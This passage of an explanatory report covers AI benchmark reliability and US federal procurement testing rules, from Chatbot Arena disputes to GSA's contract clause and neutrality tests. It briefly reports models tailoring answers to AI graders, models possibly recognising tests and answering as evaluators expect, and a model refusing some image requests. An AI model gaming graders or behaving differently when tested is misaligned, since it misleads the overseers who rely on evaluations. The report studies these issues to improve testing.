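The questions on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site of Arena (formerly LMArena), change all the time. This seems to avoid both problems, but a developer can still raise a model's score by tuning it to the kind of question visitors ask, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best.

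In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both. They audited about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Singh and many of the co-authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

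Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when all the versions are equally good. If each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real site, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

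LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The company said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It estimated that picking the best score adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes come in. It also said the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error.

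LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of roughly 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation in which, as LMArena pointed out, the researchers chose how much the scores would vary. The experiment with the identical model is more useful, and both sides interpret it correctly, since the difference was noise and the noise was enough to move a model four places. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means voters would prefer the higher model about 52% of the time. A difference that small shouldn't matter to a buyer, even if it changes the ranking.

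New votes remove the luck from a score, but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the company's first reply had ignored the cherry-picking, which gives developers a strong incentive to game the site. The version that Arena's visitors prefer may not be the one that would serve the agency's claimants best, since many of those visitors are software developers and they pose a lot of puzzles.

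The other dispute is about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To test how useful this data is, they trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
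|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. It did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LMArena replied that the experiment shows nothing about a site where people vote, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's with a correlation of 98.6%, but the models behind that figure were not necessarily trained on Arena data, and the match could be weaker for models that were. The size of the gain on the real site is therefore unknown. Some gain is likely, because 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

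LMArena promised that if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. It also promised to show more clearly which models it has retired.

### The setup behind the score

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard one. Headlines mostly used the first figure, though Faisal (2026) mentioned in *ARC Prize 2026* that it depended on a special setup. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and 62.7% in the same two harnesses. The new model therefore looks hardly better than the old one in the adapted harness, but it gained 7.6 points in the standard one.

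OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score. The standard harness deleted the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to a sixth.

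OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is useful to buyers because the same fault can occur in a product. A vendor that connects a good model through an old interface may deliver a system that loses its reasoning partway through a case. The agency should ask vendors whether their systems retain their reasoning from one step to the next and how they handle long files. It can then check the answers by testing the system on a claimant's record that runs to hundreds of pages.

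A good system can also make up for a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around a freely available Qwen model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. In each game, its agents tested guesses about the rules and saved what they confirmed, along with reusable code, in files they could read later. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard harness. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component. The competition had its own limits on time and equipment, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is the better model, but it does show that a buyer can't judge a finished system by the benchmark score of the model inside it.

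### What the metric leaves out

A buyer can misread even the plain meaning of a score. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves the player needs compared with a typical person, so a score of 48% doesn't necessarily mean that a system failed half of the games. People can finish all the games, yet OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48%. The number of moves is a sensible measure of how fast someone learns an unfamiliar game, but the benefits agency doesn't need to know that.

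A model can also rank first overall and still score low on the part that matters most to a buyer. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis reports on, has a component called alignment, which includes whether a model asks permission before acting and keeps personal data private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results in which GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best of 9.3%. An agency that holds claimants' medical and financial records would want to know the alignment score as well as the total.

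Mowshowitz also found that most of the user comments he collected on GPT-6.2 Astra were negative, despite its scores. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but is bad at working out what the user wanted. His evidence comes from people who chose to post their reactions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But his view gives the agency something specific to test. If a model is good at tailoring its answers to AI graders, benchmarks that use them will overstate its performance, and so will the agency's own AI grader unless caseworkers check a sample of the grades.

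### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some benchmarks now use work that somebody paid for, or tasks that professionals wrote from their own jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, contains 240 projects by freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. On average, a project took freelancers about 29 hours and cost around $630. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human graders then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

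At first, the best agent did this on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is closer to office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say whether the AI's is better, worse or about as good. The best model at launch matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks, and by December 2025 OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

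More recent scores are harder to use. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. For GPT-6.2 it reported a result on a second version of GDPval, which Mowshowitz lists as internal. A buyer can't inspect the tasks in an internal test or have someone else repeat it, so the test lacks two of the main advantages of a public benchmark.

Tests for law and finance mostly use detailed scoring guides. On BigLaw Bench, from the legal AI company Harvey, a model earns points for each thing that a lawyer's answer should contain and loses points for errors such as invented sources. The Finance Agent benchmark from Vals AI has 537 questions of the kind that junior analysts answer from company filings. In 2025, the best model tested got 46.8% right, at $3.79 a question. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 included results on a newer legal test from Harvey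 and several other benchmarks of professional work. Mowshowitz notes that in most of the charts, the best scores from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal, but OpenAI's models reached a given score much more cheaply. Because OpenAI chose which charts to show, they give a law firm a reason to include the cheaper models in its own trial but don't prove that those models are just as good.

Benchmarks like these make the tasks much more realistic, but the tasks still aren't the buyer's own. In late 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 40% of GDPval's tasks but completed under 2% of the Remote Labor Index projects to the required standard. Both use professional work, and the scores differ largely because the work differs. Letters about benefits are somewhat similar to GDPval's reports and spreadsheets but have little in common with the Remote Labor Index's architectural drawings.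 Both benchmarks also supply a complete brief, whereas claimants often leave out the fact that decides their case. Neither benchmark tests whether a system would notice the missing fact and ask for it.

The scores also don't measure what a failure costs. Suppose a client tries Fable 5.2 on a project that a freelancer would do for $630, paying $20 for the run and $50 to check the result. If the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time and the client hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is $70 + 0.587 × $630, or about $440. The client saves about $190 a project, even though the system fails on most of them, because a bad animation is easy to recognise. The benefits agency can't recognise a wrong letter without paying a caseworker to check it, so even a system that was right 97% of the time would exceed the agency's 2% error limit for sending letters unchecked.

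## How the US government writes testing into its purchases

If the benefits agency belonged to the US federal government, it would have to follow rules from several sources. Congress passes laws, the White House budget office instructs agencies on how to use and buy AI, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, writes terms into the contracts that vendors sign. Agencies can also use shared testing platforms and voluntary guidance. The rules cover in detail who must test and when, but so far none sets a pass mark.

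### The law for the Pentagon

Laws have the most force, but the main one on testing AI covers only the Pentagon. It is section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly defence policy law, and it took effect in December 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for evaluating models it might use in future. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office hired Scale to design tests in 2024, leads the team.

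The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and time periods for validating models, according to AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The law also sets four deadlines and requires the team to decide what level of assessment each use needs, based on its risk.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
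| 1 January 2027 | Choose which of its organisations will lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

Only the first deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon has to brief Congress within 30 days of setting up the team, but it doesn't have to tell the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) discuss the deadline in *The NDAA* but don't report whether the team exists. The same act required a separate committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but they had found no public sign of it by the end of June.

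A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A planning tool with 40 users would not count as major, even if commanders relied on it in a crisis. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and that the law is unclear about how the Pentagon should assess them.

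The law also doesn't specify what happens to a system that performs badly, so the Pentagon could repair it, restrict it or keep using it unchanged. Congress left the performance standards to the team as well, which is sensible because any number written into a law in 2025 would soon be out of date. But that leaves Congress with no standard of its own for judging the team's work.

The timetable is slow for a technology that changes several times a year. If a vendor replaces a system's model every three months, the system will get two new models in the seven months between the framework and the last deadline. The time periods for validation will matter a lot, because an assessment from June 2027 might describe a model that nobody is using by December.

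Purchasing is also moving faster than testing. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its purchasing processes so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in October, eight months before the framework is due. The Pentagon also has a rule about deploying new models within 30 days of their release. Unless the team works well ahead of its deadline, the Pentagon will choose many models before it has agreed how to assess them.

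The Section 1533 team runs until the end of 2030 without needing yearly renewal, and another part of the Pentagon then takes over its duties. Congress can change this in the 2027 act, which it was still debating in early December 2026. Summer drafts of the act included provisions on autonomous weapons, adversaries' AI abilities and buying AI.

The 2026 act gave the intelligence agencies a similar task. Section 6603 calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, covering performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

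### The White House memoranda

Most other agencies get their testing duties from two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers using AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. Agencies must follow both, but the memoranda affect vendors only through agencies' contracts. Neither applies to national security systems.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and write an assessment of its likely impact. The agency must keep monitoring the system after deployment. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency can send questions to the system and examine the answers.

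Agencies had a year to make their existing high-impact systems meet the requirements. They must stop using any that don't, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies are therefore penalized for failing to test, and each decides what score is good enough. An agency that finds its system is right 85% of the time and writes a plan for dealing with the errors may well have complied.

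Much depends on whether an agency labels a system high-impact. A system that decides benefit claims would clearly qualify, but one that answers letters is a harder case. The agency could argue that a reply only explains the rules, but a reply saying that payments will stop may lead someone to turn down a job or miss an appeal. The agency would be wise to treat the system as high-impact, especially if it plans to send replies unchecked.

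M-25-22 encourages agencies to test products before choosing one and to write contracts that let them keep testing afterwards, but it does not give them a test to use. It applies to contract competitions opened since about October 2025.

*AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes how GSA put the memoranda into practice for its own AI. Staff write a test plan and an impact statement for each system, then test its accuracy, robustness, equity and safety in a realistic setting before putting it into service. High-impact systems also need an independent evaluation plan, and teams must re-register their systems every year. The face-matching software that Login.gov uses to check people's identity is one high-impact system, and it gets additional testing and human review. Another agency could write quite different test plans and still follow the same memoranda.

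### The contract clause and its three versions

An agency can test a vendor's system properly only if the contract gives it access. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a standard clause for this, numbered 552.239-7001, which also covers data rights, security and the origin of models. The clause affects other agencies too, because they buy through GSA's contracts. GSA says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts.

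The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and let the government run automated tests "at any time using its own benchmarks". The vendor had to provide the tools. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. When placing an order, an agency and a vendor could agree to change the terms on data rights, privacy and model updates, but not those on testing.

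The March draft applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A buyer needs to test that configuration because a developer's published score might come from a different harness or a higher reasoning setting.

The government could also keep its benchmarks secret, and the draft classed them as government data. An agency that tests a vendor's service has to send it the questions, so the vendor could save them and train its next model on them. The draft banned vendors from training on government data and allowed their staff to read it only when strictly necessary. These terms gave some protection against contamination, though they couldn't prevent every leak.

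GSA had planned to add the clause to its main set of contracts that spring but delayed the change after vendors asked for more time, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a second draft in June and asked for comments by 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It issued a final version at the end of September.

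| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems in general | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Products with a language model as a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Vendor's duty on truthfulness | Commercial efforts to make the system truthful | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty |
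| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Limit on what the vendor pays for removing the system | None | A percentage set in each contract | 25% of the affected order |

The June draft kept the government's right to test with undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). In most other respects it was easier on vendors. Under the March draft, a vendor could have to pay for its system's removal if the government ended the contract because the system broke the clause's principles on truthfulness and neutrality. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft first required written notice, a chance to fix the problem and enough information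 for the vendor to understand the government's finding. But the duty on truthfulness became stricter, because it no longer depended on the vendor's efforts.

### What vendors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Many objections concerned data ownership or open-source models, but several were about testing.

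One objection was that a vendor could fail a test without knowing the standard. Speakers at a public session in July complained that the draft had no objective benchmarks, standard metrics or clear procedures, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. A bad result on an undisclosed benchmark could still lead to suspension or costs.

The speakers were right about the standard, but the government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. It could publish only its scoring guide and pass mark. Some speakers suggested relying on NIST's guidance or on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Either could improve the procedures, but neither specifies how many wrong letters an agency should accept.

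The wording on truthfulness has the same problem. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that no language model can guarantee truthful answers in all circumstances. The Coalition, whose members sell to the government, asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. No model on the market could meet the June wording if it were taken literally. But requiring reasonable efforts wouldn't show the buyer how often a model is wrong. A measured limit, such as an error rate below 2% on a random sample of the agency's letters, would protect an agency better because both sides could check whether the system met it.

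The Coalition also argued that vendors can't take responsibility for models they don't own. Many build products on another company's model and may have no access to that company's test methods. They might learn that the model has changed only when the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition wanted to limit each vendor's duties to what that vendor controls.

It is reasonable not to demand documents a vendor doesn't have, but the vendor can still test its finished product. The Coalition accepted that vendors can document how they check samples of their output. Customers need those checks even more if a vendor can't tell when the model inside its product has changed.

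For example, all three versions give vendors seven days to report a model update that makes the system materially less accurate or less safe. In the drafts, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, so a vendor that never tested its product might never have anything to report. The benefits agency would still need to check its own sample of letters every week.

The March draft also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer access to a new model before withdrawing the old one, at least 30 days before for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If a caseworker takes six minutes to grade a reply, grading 1,000 replies takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. One caseworker could finish within 30 days, but the agency would need two to finish within 15. It would also need its letters and reference answers ready before the vendor announced the change.

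Another speaker in July warned that models may recognise a test and give the answers that evaluators expect. Automated benchmarks may be especially easy to recognise because they send many similar questions in a short time. The benefits agency could reduce this risk by mixing its test letters with the day's real letters.

### The clause now in force

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments of the same qualities as before, but doesn't say whether the benchmarks can still be secret. Those qualities still include "unsolicited ideological content." Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Graders would have the same difficulty without a written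 definition.

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the drafts tied suspension to performance problems. This gives the government more power and makes test results less important, because a vendor could pass every test and still have its model suspended.

Vendors can calculate their financial risk more easily than under the June draft. Suppose an agency places a $2 million order under a $20 million contract and later ends it because the vendor broke the clause. The vendor would have to pay at most $500,000 towards removing the system. The June draft would have set the limit as a percentage of the contract's value and left the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, to fill in the percentage.

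The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from GSA's existing regulations. It will apply until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, and GSA has promised to take public comments again before issuing a regulation. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update to its main set of contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

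The clause gives the government the right to test but doesn't require any agency to do so. An agency without test questions, graders or suitable software would gain little from this right.

### The shared platform and the testing centre

GSA offers agencies some of that software through USAi, a platform it launched in August 2025. Agencies can use USAi for free to try chat, coding and document-summary tools built on several companies' models. GSA presented the platform partly as a way for agencies to explore models before deciding what to buy.

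USAi also has an evaluation console where, according to Whitman, agencies can run standard sets of tests, compare models' answers side by side and export the results for an internal review or an outside audit. The benefits agency could use the platform to see how several models answer the same letters before it asks vendors for offers. That could save it from paying for trials of models that plainly can't do the work.

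But a result from USAi shows only how a model performs on USAi, so the agency still has to test the vendor's finished product before accepting it. The platform's usage figures are also limited evidence because they show which tools staff like, and staff may like a model that writes fluent letters but misses deadlines.

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with NIST's AI testing centre to improve the evaluations on USAi. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another renaming in 2026 changed its abbreviation to CAISSI. The older names still appear in purchasing documents. For example, GSA's September 2025 plan refers to the AI Safety Institute.

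The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has an agreement to help the General Services Administration (GSA) choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real government work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans to produce guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA also promised checklists that other agencies could adapt to their own work.

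Neither announcement gave a date for any of these, so agencies couldn't plan a purchase around them. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks came out two months before the agreement and so did not result from it. The agreement should be judged by whether an agency with no AI specialists can follow the promised guidelines, since agencies with plenty of specialists need them least.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which dates from July 2026, already tests models on held-out data, but none of its first three tasks resembles answering benefits letters. The benefits agency could contribute its letters, with personal details removed, but NIST would still be testing models rather than the products vendors build with them.

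A vendor and the government can also build a shared test together, as they did with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test from October 2026 that they ran on about 30 models. This can combine the vendor's ability to recruit experts with the government's knowledge of what it needs to find out. To use such a test for a purchase, though, the government would have to keep the questions from the vendor's own model developers, or that vendor's models would have an unfair advantage.

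### One test for every agency, or one for each

The best argument for central testing is that expert work is expensive. If a specialist paid $150 an hour spends an hour writing each question, a 600-question test costs $90,000 to write, or $3,000 per model if it is used to test 30 models. If 20 agencies each wrote their own version, the total would be $1.8 million. GSA gives the same reason for its agreement with NIST, saying that agencies will avoid duplicating work, spend less and move faster from trials to full use.

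Shared tests also make results comparable and save vendors from preparing for a different test at every agency. This matters most to small companies. GovWin warned that the March draft's paperwork and notices could be hardest on them, and PSC (2026), a contractors' association, asked GSA to phase the clause in. Even the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which wanted fewer duties for vendors, proposed a more central system, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the leading AI developers and publish a list of accepted companies for contractors to use.

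However, the savings depend on agencies doing the same work. Twenty agencies that need to read scanned forms could share most of a test, but agencies that answer letters about different laws would each need their own letters and reference answers. A central test of general letter-writing would cost each agency little, but it wouldn't check whether a system would get the benefits agency's 14-day deadline right.

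The right pass mark also varies between agencies. The benefits agency's 2% error limit for sending replies unchecked was based on a cost of $200 per wrong letter. Another agency might use AI to answer questions about museum opening hours, and a mistake there might cost $20. If checking a reply cost the same at both agencies, the museum limit would be 20%. A system with a 5% error rate would then be good enough for museum questions but not for benefits, so a single government-wide pass mark would not suit both.

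Supporters of central testing say it saves time, while critics can point to section 1533, which gives the Pentagon about a year and a half to write its framework. An agency can start sooner if a suitable shared test already exists, but it may wait a long time for someone else to write one. The benefits agency shouldn't delay a small trial with its own letters just because better guidance may arrive next year.

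A fault in a single shared test could lead every agency that relies on it to make the same bad purchase. Vendors would also have a strong reason to tune their models to that test, since a high score could win them customers across the government. Separate tests are usually smaller and less carefully made, but a vendor can't easily tune a product to all of them at once.

Agencies should therefore probably share the parts of testing that are expensive to build and similar everywhere, such as tests of security and document reading, software for running tests, and statistical advice. Each agency should supply its own cases, decide how serious each kind of mistake is, and set its own pass mark. Small agencies with similar work could share graders.

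Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for accepting assessments that other agencies have already done. To make an assessment reusable, the first agency has to record the exact model version, settings and software it tested, and the kinds of cases it used. If the second agency is buying a different setup, it should run the test again, which it can do only if the first agency has kept the questions and reference answers and has the right to share them.

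## Political neutrality as a purchasing requirement

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of buying language models, so agencies have to decide what counts as meeting it. They can't look up whether a reply about welfare policy is neutral the way a caseworker can look up whether a letter gives the right deadline, and people with different politics would often grade the same reply differently.

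### The executive order and M-26-04

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agency heads to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

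The word "intentionally" makes this hard to enforce with a test. A test can show that a model's answers lean one way, but the lean may come from training text that nobody at the company chose for its politics. The order also lets vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as their own test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). A vendor that openly described its model's slant would meet that part of the order, though presumably not the part requiring neutrality.

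The White House budget office issued its instructions in a memorandum by its director in December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must write the order's two principles into new contracts for language models. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

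M-26-04 relies mainly on documents. An agency must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. If the agency thinks its planned use requires more, it can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Bias results are therefore optional, and an agency can meet the minimum without seeing a bias score, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described M-26-04 as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias. M-26-04 also sets no pass mark for agencies that do ask for a score.

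Hickok (2026) criticised memorandum M-26-04 in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency can rely less on a vendor's self-evaluation by asking for the test method along with the score, which the memorandum allows, and repeating the test on topics the agency chooses.

Vought also recognises that neutrality matters more for some uses than others. He expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The benefits agency's letters are probably similar, since most claimants ask about their payments. A public chatbot that anyone can question about welfare reform would need more testing for neutrality.

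### What happened to neutrality in the GSA clause

The General Services Administration put the neutrality principle into its standard contract clause and later took most of it out. GSA's March 2026 draft named DEI, as the order had, but left out the exception for judgments the user asks for. Read literally, the draft could have barred a model from writing a speech for one side of a debate, even if an official had asked for it.

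The June draft made the ban more specific. According to Letson and colleagues, it prohibited vendors from deliberately introducing partisan judgments through their choice of training data, further training, reference documents or system prompts. This was a reasonable way to cover finished products, because a vendor can alter a product's slant without changing its model. But it also made companies that only configure other companies' models responsible for political balance.

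The final clause, in force since October, no longer bans partisan judgments. Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, as saying the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually".

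But GSA can't repeal an executive order. An agency that buys through GSA's contracts still has to follow M-26-04 and may have to add its own neutrality terms.

### The Pentagon's order for objectivity benchmarks

The Pentagon planned to go further and measure neutrality. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, it ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as "a primary procurement criterion". He didn't define objectivity or say which subjects the benchmarks should cover.

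The same strategy sets a second primary criterion, which is whether a vendor can deliver its latest models within 30 days of public release. It doesn't explain how to choose between a model that arrives quickly and one that scores better on objectivity.

The 90 days ended on 9 April. The office may have written the benchmarks, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published them. On 20 October, it issued guidance on the two principles to its purchasing officials. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, wording for invitations to vendors, and wording for contracts. John Tenaglia, who signed the guidance, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon adapt the wording to the risk of its purchase. The templates put M-26-04's approach into practice,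 and they give purchasing officials documents to collect but no score to compare.

### The case for requiring neutrality

The order mainly argues that the government should be slow to regulate AI that private customers buy, but has a duty not to spend public money on models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Americans will increasingly learn from AI, so slanted models would distort what they learn. At the signing, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

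The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A second refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

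These examples need different tests. A grader can compare a picture of the Founding Fathers with the historical record. A tester can request the images of achievement for several races and count the refusals. The answer about misgendering is a moral judgment. Most graders would probably reject it, but they would be applying their own moral views. Two of the examples involve images, while the order's requirements apply to language models. M-26-04 extends its guidance to image generators only "where practicable".

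Supporters can also argue that developers already decide how their models answer political questions, so an agency that doesn't test for slant is accepting decisions it hasn't examined. A contracting officer can't enforce a neutrality requirement if nobody has measured whether models meet it, which is a good reason to want benchmarks.

### How a paired-prompt test works

M-26-04 names one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The tester asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides of an issue and checks whether the model helps both sides as readily and as thoroughly. The benefits agency could ask a chatbot to write a short case for requiring unemployed claimants to look for work and, in a separate conversation, a short case against it.

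A grader might score willingness from 0 for a refusal to 2 for full help, and depth from 1 for a bare assertion to 5 for several well-supported arguments. The first results might look like this:

| | Case for the requirement | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developed arguments | 4 | 2 |
| Warnings that the text is one-sided | 0 | 1 |
| Willingness (0–2) | 2 | 1 |
| Depth (1–5) | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the agency considers a pair balanced when the willingness scores match and the depth scores differ by no more than one point. This pair fails both tests. But answers vary between runs, so the agency should repeat each request. If the depth scores over five runs are 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4 for one side and 2, 4, 4, 3 and 4 for the other, the averages are 3.8 and 3.4. If the warning also appears only once, the first result was mostly due to chance.

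The agency needs many pairs on different issues because one pair is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs are even, 20 favour the left and 10 favour the right. The model treats the two sides unequally on 30% of the issues, but that doesn't prove that it leans left overall. If each uneven pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten. With 200 pairs, a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would happen only a little over 1% of the time.

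The agency should report the share of uneven pairs as well as the overall lean. A model that strongly favours the left on housing and the right on crime could have no overall lean, yet people asking about either subject would get slanted help. The agency should also report refusals separately, because a model that refuses every political request treats both sides equally but would be useless to an official who has to prepare a minister for a debate.

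Grading is difficult because graders can see which side a text supports. They may find arguments they agree with more thorough, and an AI grader may share the slant of the model it is grading. The agency could have two people with opposing politics score every pair, then review the pairs they disagree on. If both find the case against the requirement less thorough, their politics are unlikely to be the reason.

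As with its other tests, the agency should keep some pairs private and run them on the finished product, since a vendor's system prompt could make the product more cautious about one political side.

### What the critics dispute

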